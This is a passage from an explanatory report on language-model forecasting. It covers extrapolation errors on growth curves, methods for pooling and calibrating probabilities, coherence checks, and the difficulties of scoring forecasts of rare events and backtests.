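The simulated populations never exceeded a million people, so the largest errors come from impossible forecasts. In the smaller model, post-training hardly changed the median error, but it made the error more than ten times larger in 41% of epidemics. In the larger model, that share was 63%. Size and post-training each made the long-range forecasts worse, and together they made them worse still, but the 16-day forecasts showed no such pattern.

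This is the study's only test that varies model size and post-training directly. However, the model in this test continues a list of numbers without checking whether they are plausible, and a model that answers a question in words might catch the error. The test also can't separate the effects of the different parts of post-training.

### Real epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

The researchers then repeated the test on historical data, again as unlabelled numbers.

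| Data | Forecasts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 60 countries, 30 to 210 days ahead | −0.54 |
| US house prices | 19 cities, 36 months from December 2005 | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | 12 episodes, 12 to 48 months ahead | −0.59 |
| Measles | 1,339 state seasons from 1928 to 1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent influenza | 50 regional seasons | +0.14 |
| Influenza, 1919 to 1951 | Explosive epidemic years only | +0.22 |

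Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trends had already broken. Any method that extrapolates growth will do badly on such cases, so the data can't show how often models fail this way in ordinary use.

For measles, the analysis used every season with enough data from the 35 before the vaccine, whether or not it was severe. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead, crossed zero by eight weeks and was negative from twelve. This is better evidence, but it is fragile. Without the three Mistral models, the 16-week correlation shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20, which could easily be chance. Most of the measles forecasts were also too low. At 16 weeks, 79% of the actual counts were above the models' 90th percentile, when only 10% should have been. The same set of forecasts also included some enormous overestimates.

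Influenza showed no reversal, and neither of its correlations is distinguishable from zero. The researchers had said in advance that the cause of the reversal was accelerating growth with a risk of a break, rather than anything special about diseases. Influenza fits that explanation because it grows less explosively than measles. However, the older influenza data covered only seven models, so that part of the test is weak.

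### Knowing about a crisis without using it

Ignorance of the episodes doesn't explain the hyperinflation result. The researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, and 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. The other two answers were about Indonesia in the years before its currency collapsed, and they correctly described the boom of those years. Yet naming the country and its inflation data in the forecasting prompt did nothing to remove the reversal.

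These questions were easier than the forecasts. A model can know that prices were exploding without knowing when they stopped, and the explosion alone is a reason to expect further increases. A forecast by Claude Opus 4.6 for Brazil's hyperinflation of 1985 to 1989 is better evidence that a model can know something relevant without using it, though it is a single, extreme example. The model wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but it followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

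Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found a related gap in models trained to forecast news events. Simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. When the researchers forced a model to answer before it had written any reasoning, it usually gave the same answer it would have given afterwards. They didn't test growth curves, but if the same holds there, a remark about currency reform in the middle of the reasoning comes too late to change the forecast much.

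### Which prompts helped

When Merrill and colleagues added a general warning that "the current trend may or may not continue", the correlation improved substantially only for house prices, from −0.67 to −0.26. It went from −0.54 to −0.60 for COVID-19 and from −0.59 to −0.50 for hyperinflation.

Naming the subject usually worked better. For COVID-19, giving the country and starting date raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, in a slightly different set of models. The correlation rose from negative to positive for house prices, and part of the way to zero for measles and the simulated epidemics. But a model given the country and date may be drawing on training data about what COVID-19 did next, and recent models' training data includes a great deal about the housing crash. Such data can't help a model predict a break that hasn't happened yet.

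A vaguer prompt for the measles data is therefore more informative. It described the numbers only as tracking a communicable disease in a population, which gave the models nothing specific to recall. With this prompt, the correlation 20 weeks ahead went from −0.50 to −0.08, but at 12 weeks it went only from −0.49 to −0.39. These correlations reflect how the models rank, so they can improve even if the average forecast is no more accurate.

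### Would newer models or more reasoning help?

Apart from the Llama comparison, the evidence is observational. More capable models also tend to be newer and to differ in their training data and post-training, any of which might cause the reversal. The pattern holds among ten OpenAI models alone (−0.80), so differences between companies are an unlikely explanation.

For every test outside the game, the researchers set models that can reason at length to their minimum reasoning setting. Limited evidence suggests that more reasoning would not have helped. Among 11 models that reasoned during the game, the correlation at turn 270 was −0.56, slightly worse than for the whole group. Rerunning three strong models with more reasoning on some of the measles data hardly changed their scores at 16 and 20 weeks, though it helped GPT-5.1 at 8 and 12 weeks. The study includes no model newer than Claude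 Opus 4.6, so it can't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 have the same fault.

### Forecasts that stay too close to no change

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) asked models to forecast the share prices of 40 medium-sized companies three and six months ahead. The models chose among five classes, with a rise or fall of more than 15% counted as strong. Strong moves made up 73% of the outcomes but, even with relevant news in the prompt, only 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts and 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Most models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Claude Opus 5 scored 38% at six months but only 14% at three.

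Tan and colleagues call this a conservative bias, but they also blame their fixed 15% threshold. Making the model choose a single class exaggerates the problem. A model that gives a 30% chance to a moderate rise, 25% to a strong rise and 20% to a strong fall will answer "up", which hides the 45% it gives to strong moves. Shares also tend to rise and fall together, so 40 companies over the same few months provide fewer independent tests than they seem to.

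In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how far a share price would move. For Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3, the median forecast was 0.37 to 0.44 times the size of the actual move. But a good forecast should be smaller than most outcomes, because it averages over possible rises and falls. If a share is equally likely to rise 10% or fall 6%, the average is a 2% rise, which is much smaller than either move. The researchers also kept only cases in which the evidence at the time pointed towards the move that followed, which makes caution look worse than it would in practice.

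The evidence from other kinds of question is mixed:

- *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models gave lower probabilities than prediction markets to outcomes that the markets rated nearly certain. It compared them on outcomes that did happen, where any caution looks like a mistake.
- *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* compared models with human forecasters on 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. The models often moved in the right direction but by too little. None had more than 8 billion parameters.
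- *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) had models forecast simulated series in which each value partly carries over to the next. Smaller models showed biases like those of people, while larger ones were close to correct over a few steps.
- *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether models prefer the status quo or change. Many of their prompts combined a status quo label with a preselected option or a hint of approval.

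Staying close to the status quo can also be right. In an example from Metaculus, professional forecasters gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the Super Bowl in 2025, partly because he had attended the previous two. AI forecasters, leaning towards the status quo, gave 20%, and he didn't attend. After a sharp rise in China's youth unemployment, the professionals expected the usual seasonal fall, but the AI forecasters correctly thought the rise might last.

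### Telling the two errors apart

A model can check its forecast against today's value and the value if the recent trend continues. For the city's cases six weeks ahead, these are 800 and 51,200. If the forecast's 10th percentile is 2,000 and its 90th is 20,000, it gives less than a 10% chance that cases will fall below today's count, because 2,000 is above 800. It also gives less than a 10% chance that cases will double six more times, because 20,000 is below 51,200.

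Steep trends sometimes hold, as AI's progress on software tasks did in early 2026, so none of these forecasts is automatically wrong. But the forecaster should have evidence about how long such growth usually lasts. Looking for a hard limit also helps. Twelve more doublings would mean 3.3 million new cases in a week, which is impossible in a city of half a million people.

The user can check a model's past forecasts by counting how many outcomes fell outside the predicted range. About 10% should fall below the 10th percentile and 10% above the 90th. Too many below suggests that the model underestimates the chance that a trend will break, and too many above suggests that it underestimates growth. The size of the largest misses also matters, because more capable models in Merrill and colleagues' study had better counts at the upper end but worse scores.

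### Mixing a trend and a break

To correct for either error, the forecaster can treat the end of the growth as a separate event. It first names what could end the growth, such as school closures or too few people left to infect, and says what would then happen to the numbers, because a warning that "trends may change" is too vague to estimate.

The next step is to estimate the chance of the break without using the trend forecast. Comparable outbreaks are the best source, and could supply the earlier figure of 20% a week. If there are none, a zero-count estimate is a rough substitute. Cases have grown for three weeks without a break, so the continuous formula gives growth a 3/9 (33%) chance of lasting another six weeks and a 3/15 (20%) chance of lasting another twelve.

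The forecaster then makes one forecast for each scenario and averages them, weighting each by its scenario's probability, as with forecasts from rival models. Suppose the question is whether the city will have more than 20,000 cases in the sixth week. If the chance is 90% when growth lasts and 5% when it ends earlier, the answer is 0.26 × 90% + 0.74 × 5%, or about 27%. A model that considered only the trend would have estimated 90%.

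Averaging the scenarios' percentiles gives the wrong answer. If the central forecasts are 51,200 with growth and 600 with a break, their weighted average is about 13,800, which may be unlikely in both scenarios. The 90th percentile of the mixture is the number that the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding when each scenario is weighted by its probability. If every outcome with growth is higher than every outcome with a break, the 90th percentile six weeks ahead is at about the 62nd percentile of the growth scenario. At twelve weeks, growth has only a 7% chance of lasting, so the 90th percentile is at about the 97th percentile of the break scenario.

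The two scenarios overlap, since growth that ends in the eleventh week still leaves a very high count. It is easier to have a program simulate many possible futures, each with its own break date, and read the percentiles from the results. The user should also vary the chance of a break, because the answer can depend heavily on it. If that chance is 10% a week instead of 20%, growth has a 28% chance of lasting twelve weeks, and the 90th percentile moves back into the growth scenario.

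## Combining estimates into one reported probability

By this stage a forecaster has several estimates of the chance of a flood next year at the same flood wall. The wall's own record gives 1.2%, the record that includes similar walls gives 0.11%, and the near misses give 0.6%. A language model asked three times might add 1%, 1.5% and 12%. The town council wants one number, and for an event this rare, the method of combining the estimates can make that number several times higher or lower.

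An estimate that builds on an earlier one should replace it rather than be averaged with it. The 0.11% already takes account of the wall's 80 quiet years, so averaging it with the 1.2% would count those years twice and give 0.66%, six times the figure based on more evidence. The same caution applies to the answer of a model that saw the counts in its prompt, because that answer is partly based on them.

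### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

The obvious method is to average the probabilities, which statisticians call *linear pooling*. The main alternative, *logarithmic pooling*, combines the odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% means odds of 1/9. For two forecasts, logarithmic pooling multiplies the odds, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or *log odds*, and converting back.

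| Two forecasts | Average | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% and 80% | 55% | 57% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.001% and 10% | 5.0% | 0.1% |

The choice between averaging forecasts and pooling them logarithmically hardly matters when the forecasts are near the middle of the probability scale. It matters a lot near zero, because the average of two forecasts can't be lower than half the larger one, however small the other is. Logarithmic pooling gives low probabilities more influence on the result, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites as an advantage.

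The right pooling rule depends on why the forecasts differ. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when the forecasts describe alternative cases, exactly one of which applies. Suppose the wall is either sound, with a 0.1% chance of a flood, or cracked, with a 10% chance, and both are equally likely. The chance of a flood is then about 5%, but logarithmic pooling would give about 1%, which is far too low. Logarithmic pooling is exact in a few special cases, such as when two forecasts repeat the same evidence, and is a reasonable choice when the forecasts are noisy readings of the same facts.

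Another rule multiplies the odds without taking a root, then divides out the base rate that the forecasts share. It applies when the forecasts rest on independent evidence. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and two engineers find separate warning signs that each raise the estimate to 3%. Multiplying the odds and dividing once by the base-rate odds gives 8.7%. Without the division, the answer is 0.1%, far below the base rate. The plain average, 3%, is too low here because, as *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains, averaging counts the shared prior information twice and pulls the result towards it. Repeated runs of one language model are far from independent, though, because they share training data and often find the same articles.

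Pooling odds is sensitive to forecasts that are far too low. If one forecast is 10% and the other is a careless one in a billion, the pooled odds give about 1 in 95,000, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes the result zero. Averaging probabilities is more sensitive to forecasts that are too high. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting system that counts a failed run as 50%. With four runs at 1% and one failure, the average is 10.8%, while the pooled odds give 2.5%.

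A sensible compromise is to pool the odds of repeated runs, or take their median, and to average the estimates from rival explanations. If a model answers 1%, 1.5% and 12%, the average is 4.8%, the pooled odds give 2.7% and the median is 1.5%. Before choosing a method, the forecaster should find out whether the 12% came from variation between runs or from a different explanation.

### What tests of pooling show

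In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested pooling on ForecastBench, a running collection of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. A single run of their system averaged a Brier score of 0.1182. The mean of ten runs scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. Murphy found that averaging log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. These results are little evidence about rare events, because the Brier score barely changes between one small probability and another. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 5% scores only about 0.002 worse on average than a forecast of 1%.

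Combining different models can also offset their individual errors. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 forecasters in 16 groups and learned the weights for each pair from earlier questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model. Each group had about 70 possible pairs, so this is weaker evidence than if the pair had been chosen in advance. Adding more models did not consistently help.

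In tests by Alur and colleagues, asking another model to read the forecasts and choose a number worked worse than plain averaging because the model gave outliers too much weight. The model's Brier score was 0.1168, which improved to 0.1125 when it had to identify the disagreements, search for facts that would resolve them, and change the average only if it was highly confident. Murphy found a similar method worse than the mean.

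An outlier may still be the only run that found the relevant fact. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025, which it did not. Their mean was 57%, but one run estimated 28% after finding that the site used static map images, which take years to update.

### Checking related forecasts against each other

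Forecasts of related events have to obey the rules of probability, and a forecaster can check this long before anyone knows the outcome.

| Check | Rule | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its negation total 100% | 3% for a flood, 93% for no flood |
| Longer deadline | More time can't make an event less likely | 2% by 2028, 1.5% by 2030 |
| Broader event | A general event is at least as likely as a special case | 1% for any flood, 1.3% for one from melting snow |
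| Full list | All the alternatives total 100%, including "something else" | The known causes of power cuts share 100% |

A model can pass these checks and still give poor estimates. If it gives 1% for a flood next year and 1% for a flood in the next ten years, it passes the deadline check, although a steady 1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over ten years. The list check also doesn't show how much probability to leave for "something else". For the power cuts, the 16% came from the Good–Turing estimate.

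When an event is rare, two estimates can also differ by a large factor even though their total is close to 100%. Suppose a model gives a 0.1% chance of a flood and, in a separate chat, a 99.0% chance of no flood. The total is 99.1%, but the second answer implies a 1% chance of a flood, ten times the first.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such gaps by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the inconsistent forecasts. The forecasts serve as prices in a simulated market whose rules make errors near 0 and 100% more expensive. If p is the stated probability of the event and q is the one implied by its negation, the profit works out as

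−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q))).

The check fails if the score reaches 0.01. Around 50%, p and q have to differ by about ten percentage points to fail. If p is 0.1%, a q of 2% is enough to fail. But the tenfold gap between 0.1% and 1% scores only 0.005 and passes, so for rare events it is worth checking the ratio of p to q as well.

Forecasters should check that estimates are coherent before pooling them. In an example from *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, one judge gives a 60% probability to two events both happening but 0% to one of them, and the average over three judges is still incoherent. After logarithmic pooling over a list of alternatives, forecasters must rescale the results to total 100%.

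### Does enforcing coherence improve accuracy?

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an election. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one of these numbers is wrong. The smallest change that removes the contradiction makes both 45%. This brings both forecasts closer to the truth if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

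One study tested remedies for incoherent forecasts on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. For each question, one model wrote related questions, such as the negation or a full list of alternatives, and GPT-5.1 forecast each separately using a news search. The probabilities in each set should have totaled 100%, but the root-mean-square error was 47 percentage points for full lists of alternatives and 22 for an event and its negation.

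| Remedy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model reads all the related forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% |
| Same, without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Average of ten runs per question | −6.6% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts coherent | −2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make them coherent | +4.0% |

The trained model also reduced the violations by 82 to 90%. The last two remedies removed every violation, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate, so coherence alone did little to improve accuracy. Another version of the trained model was given the reasoning from ten runs of the same question and no related questions. It improved the score by 8.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best result, so most of the gain seems to come from comparing reasons. Yuan and colleagues note that the earlier work on consistency checks found more consistent forecasters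 to be more accurate, so a failed check is still a useful warning.

Automatic repairs are particularly risky for small probabilities. Suppose a model gives 1.5% to a flood from rain, 1% to one from melting snow, 0.1% to one from any other cause, and 99% to no flood. The total is 101.6%. The smallest repair subtracts half a percentage point from each of the three larger numbers and sets "any other cause" to exactly zero. Dividing every number by 1.016 instead keeps "any other cause" at just under 0.1%. Rechecking the reasoning to find which number was wrong is better still.

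### Platt scaling

If a model's forecasts are wrong in a regular way, a formula can correct them. The most common one, *Platt scaling*, dates from 1999:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

The forecaster chooses *a* and *b* to fit past forecasts and outcomes. If b is 0, an *a* above 1 pushes every forecast away from 50%, and an *a* below 1 pulls it towards 50%.

Alur and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were too close to 50%. One model, asked whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month, calculated that such a record falls in about 0.13% of weeks, which implies a chance of about 0.6% over the month. Yet it raised its estimate of the chance that the record would be broken from 2% to 3% to allow for unknowns. The researchers corrected for this tendency by setting *a* to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work, and the Brier score improved from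 0.1140 to 0.1076. Metaculus fitted the correction to bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments and gained 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones.

| Forecast | After scaling with a = √3 | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18.7% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.6 |
| 3% | 0.24% | 12 |
| 1% | 0.035% | 29 |
| 0.1% | 0.0006% | 157 |

For the swimming record, 0.24% is closer to the calculated rate than 3%. But Alur and colleagues found the largest gains for forecasts of 20 to 40% and 60 to 80%, where the correction is mild. Nobody has shown that the same *a* is right at 3%, where it divides the forecast by 12.

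Scaling away from 50% can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. If the base rate is 1% and a model forecasts 3% because it found a warning sign, scaling gives 0.24%, about a quarter of the base rate. A forecaster who thinks the model gave the warning sign too little weight should instead scale away from the base rate, by choosing *b* so that a forecast of 1% stays at 1%. With the same *a*, the 3% then becomes 6.6%, about 27 times as high as 0.24%. The forecaster therefore has to know whether the model's forecast was too close to 50% or too close to the base rate.

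The gains don't always carry over to other models and questions. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the same √3 made GPT-5.1's Brier score 1.7% worse. Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* found that models were overconfident, the opposite of hedging. A version of Platt scaling fitted to questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket improved Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.146 to 0.129 on later questions from those sites. On questions from another market, Kalshi, the same method worsened the score of the open model Qwen3-32B from 0.238 to 0.251.

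### Caps and floors

Many forecasting systems keep their probabilities between a fixed floor and a matching cap. Murphy's system keeps its submitted forecasts between 2% and 98%. In Metaculus's survey of 39 bot makers from its autumn 2025 tournament, capping was the practice that most clearly separated the better prize winners from the rest, with a correlation of 0.48. Among winners, 47% of the top 15 used caps, compared with 29% of the bottom half. The caps may not have caused the better scores, since careful builders may do many things well. But a cap limits the damage when a bot misreads a question or relies on an outdated page, where one very confident error can erase a season's gains.

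A floor on reported probabilities can cause large errors that barely affect a tournament score. Suppose the true chance of an event is one in a million and the floor is 1%. Reporting 1% worsens the average Brier score by only 0.0001, but the forecast is 10,000 times too high. An insurer covering a loss of $1 billion would budget $10 million for it instead of $1,000. With 200 independent events like this, the floor implies an 87% chance that at least one happens, when the real chance is 0.02%. If the 200 events were mutually exclusive, their reported probabilities would add up to 200%, which is incoherent because the total can't exceed 100%.

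Even without the fixed floor, a forecaster shouldn't report "one in a million" without allowing for the chance that the calculation behind it may be wrong. For the engineer's model of the wall, that allowance raised the probability from one in a million to about one in 10,000. This figure acts as a floor, but it depends on the question. A physical law supported by thousands of experiments would justify a much lower floor, and a vaguely worded question might justify 1% or more. The forecaster should apply the floor last, because Platt scaling afterwards would turn a floor of 1% into 0.035%.

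### A calibrator that reports its uncertainty

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* presents a *Beta-Bernoulli calibrator*, which corrects a probability and reports how uncertain it is. A small language model reads the question and a larger model's forecast, then returns a *Beta distribution*, which is equivalent to a prior based on *a* imaginary occurrences and *b* imaginary non-occurrences. The mean, a/(a+b), is the corrected forecast, and the spread shows how strongly the evidence supports it. The full system mixes five of these distributions so that it can represent a split opinion.

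A model can't learn the spread from outcomes alone. A forecast with a = 30 and b = 20 has a mean of 60%, and so does one with a = 3 and b = 2. Both get the same score whether or not the event happens, although the second is much less certain. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus. For Polymarket, they used how the price moved over time, which is different from disagreement between people.

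The calibrator was trained on 7,824 questions and tested on 1,614 later ones. It improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, or to 0.128 without the human forecasts. The average human forecast scored 0.061. On the Kalshi questions, where Platt scaling had failed, the calibrator improved Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.228. Its spread also predicted the size of the errors better than the models' own stated confidence did.

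The design has limitations for unseen events that these results don't reveal. The Metaculus data sorted human forecasts into 100 bins, with everything from zero to 1% in the same bin, so the calibrator could not learn from them to tell one in a million from one in 200. The researchers also kept both parameters above 1 to prevent extreme predictions, so no single distribution in the mixture can peak at a probability of zero. A narrow spread is also misleading if everyone agrees on a forecast because nobody knows anything.

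### When one number is not enough

For a single bet on next year, only the mean probability matters. Say there is a 10% chance that the wall has a hidden fault. With the fault, it would flood one year in ten, and without it, never. The chance of a flood next year is then 1%, the same as for a wall with a known rate of 1%. But the chance of floods in both of the next two years is 1 in 1,000 with the possibly faulty wall and only 1 in 10,000 with the other. The difference also matters to someone who can get new evidence, because inspecting the possibly faulty wall could be worth a lot and inspecting the other would be worth very little.

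A reported range should come with an explanation of what it covers, because "0.2% to 1.2%" could mean the spread of repeated answers, the effect of changing the prior, or a disagreement about which record applies. The spread of answers from one model is usually the least informative of these, since all the runs may share the same mistake.

If draining the marsh doubled the risk, the 0.11% from similar walls and the 0.6% from near misses become about 0.2% and 1.2%. These estimates come from different records, and it isn't clear which is the better guide to this river, so averaging them is appropriate. Equal weights give 0.7%. The forecaster could report "about 0.7%, or between 0.2% and 1.2% depending on how much weight this river's four high rises deserve, assuming that draining the marsh doubled the risk". The council can use the 0.7% in a budget, and it knows that a hydrologist's study of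 the high rises and the marsh would narrow the range most.

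## Scoring forecasts of events that almost never happen

The town council now has a forecast of 0.7% for a flood next year. If the wall holds, as it almost certainly will, the council still won't know whether the forecast was good, because a year without a flood would also be likely if the true probability were 0.07% or 5%. We can grade a forecaster of rare events only by scoring many forecasts together, and the usual scores and question sets work badly for this.

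### What a tenfold error costs

Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is q. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

If an event's true chance is p, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), and a forecast of q increases that score by (p − q)². If the true chance is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, the increase is 0.009², or about 0.00008. Forecasting 50.9% for a fair coin increases the score by the same amount.

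With the log score, the expected cost of the error is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For the same forecast, this is 0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999), or 0.0230 − 0.0090, which is about 0.014 nats (the unit of the log score with natural logarithms). The penalty for the 50.9% coin forecast is only 0.00016 nats, nearly 90 times smaller. The log score also penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The penalty for forecasting 1% when the true chance is 0.1% is 0.0067 nats, about half the penalty for forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 1%. The Brier score penalises these two mistakes equally.

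The log score is therefore better for rare events, but it is very sensitive to errors in the answer key. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% when a search system decided the answers to generated questions. If 1% of answers are reversed, events with a true chance of 0.1% will seem to happen 1.1% of the time, and accurate forecasts will look 11 times too low. They also show that cautious forecasts score better when the key contains such errors. In their example, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster facing a 1% error rate gets the best log score by raising every forecast below about 2% to 2% and lowering every forecast above about 98% to 98%. A floor can therefore improve a score without making the forecasts more accurate.

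### Three hundred questions for one event

If every event in a test has a true chance of 1%, the probability that none of n independent events happens is 0.99^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 300, which matches the rule of three (3/0.01 = 300). A researcher therefore needs about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. If the true chance were 0.1%, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one event in 300 questions.

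| Events in 300 questions | Probability if the true chance is 1% | Probability if it is 0.1% | Which the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 74.1% | 0.1%, by 15 to 1 |
| One | 14.9% | 22.2% | 0.1%, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Two | 22.4% | 3.3% | 1%, by 7 to 1 |
| Three or more | 57.8% | 0.4% | 1%, by about 160 to 1 |

A single event in 300 questions slightly favours a forecast of 0.1% over one of 1%, because a 1% chance would produce three events on average. So even if the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who always says 0.1% gets a better score than one who always says 1% when 300 questions produce no events or only one, which happens about 20% of the time. With 100 questions, the 0.1% forecaster gets the better score only when there are no events, which happens 37% of the time. These percentages are the same for the Brier score and the log score.

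### Averages that hide the lowest forecasts

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the events happened. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. If a tenth of the forecasts are at 0.1% and should be at 1%, they add 0.09 percentage points to this average. The same number of forecasts near 60% that are off by 5 points would add 0.5 points.

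Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose half the forecasts in the lowest bin are 0.1% for events with a true chance of 1%, and the other half are 5% for events with a true chance of 4.1%. The average forecast and the average true chance are both 2.55%, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated.

A better forecaster can be less well calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives five favourites, including the eventual winner, 10% each and the rest 0.5% each. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, but their forecasts are more useful and have a better total log score over the 100 questions (3.2 versus 5.6, where lower is better).

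The average Brier score also gives little weight to rare events when a test mixes them with common ones. In another of their examples, half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half have one of 5%. Forecasting the base rates scores about 0.149. Predicting every rare-event question perfectly improves this only to 0.125, while a modest improvement on the even-chance questions alone brings it to about 0.1. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with the base rate because a low Brier score alone doesn't show that a model's forecasts are informative about individual questions. This comparison has to be made separately for rare events.

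Nobody can ask 300 independent questions about one flood wall, so researchers have to pool different events. They should pool only events that are unseen in the same way. Suppose a test has 250 new instances of familiar kinds of event and 50 events of kinds that have never happened, all with a true chance of 1%. A model that gives 1% to the familiar kinds and 0.1% to the new kinds predicts 2.55 events in total, when it should predict three. No count of the events that occur could reveal such a small difference, even though the model's estimate is ten times too low for every event of a new kind.

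### Questions that share a cause

The figure of 300 assumes independent questions. If the questions come in 30 groups of ten, and the events in each group always happen together or not at all, there are effectively only 30 independent questions. The chance that at least one of the 1% events happens falls from 95% to 26%. When one happens, nine others happen with it, so the probabilities from a well-calibrated forecaster who expected three events in total look much too low.

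Gambling can also beat honest forecasting when events share a cause. Paleka and colleagues describe a hidden coin toss that decides whether every flip in a later series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. The honest forecast for each flip is 50%, with an expected log score of 0.69, where lower is better. A forecaster who always says two-thirds expects 0.64 if the hidden toss favored heads and 0.87 if it didn't. For a forecaster who always says one-third, these scores are swapped. Over a long series, one of these two gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster.

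With rare events, the equivalent gamble is to assume that the period will be quiet. Most periods are quiet, so a model that assigns almost no probability to wars, crashes and epidemics will often score highest. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with a new forecasting date for each, so that one large event can't decide all the results.

### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

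A forecaster can get more evidence from each year by predicting the river's highest level instead of only whether it will go over the wall. Every year then produces a useful result, even without a flood. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which graded the growth-curve forecasts, works for these too. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and y is the actual outcome, then

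CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most z?", and the integral adds it up over every z. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to a peak of 2 metres and a peak of 4 metres, and the river reaches 3. For every threshold between 2 and 4 metres the forecast was 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. At all other thresholds the score is zero. The CRPS is 0.25 × 2 metres, or 0.5 metres.

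The choice of score can reverse a ranking of models. In the strategy game where growth can collapse, Merrill and colleagues converted the models' numerical forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts at a single threshold. For the four quantities that can collapse, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.50 when the yes-or-no forecasts were scored with the Brier score, but −0.50 when the numerical forecasts were scored with CRPS at the longest range.

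CRPS doesn't solve the problem of small probabilities, though. If two forecasts differ only in whether they give the river a 1% or a 0.1% chance of going over the wall, the wrong one's score is worse by 0.00008 for each metre of river level over which they differ. The penalty becomes large only when a misplaced probability covers a very long range, as it did for the forecasts that followed the doubling curve. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting CRPS or the log score alongside ordinary Brier scores, or using Brier scores at several high thresholds.

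### Past questions that give away their answers

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often run a *backtest*, in which they pick a past date and ask a model about later events whose outcomes are already known. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this gives misleading results.

A model can sometimes deduce the answer from the fact that the question is already being graded. In 2021, a forecaster might have been unsure whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model can deduce from a 2025 grading date that the answer is no. Similarly, a collection of questions settled by 2024 could include one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 only if the war had already begun. At least 3.8% of the questions in one collection had been settled early in this way. If an event has never happened and the deadline is far off, an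 early answer can usually only be yes, so such a collection includes the surprises and leaves out the events that still haven't happened. The solution is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the grading date.

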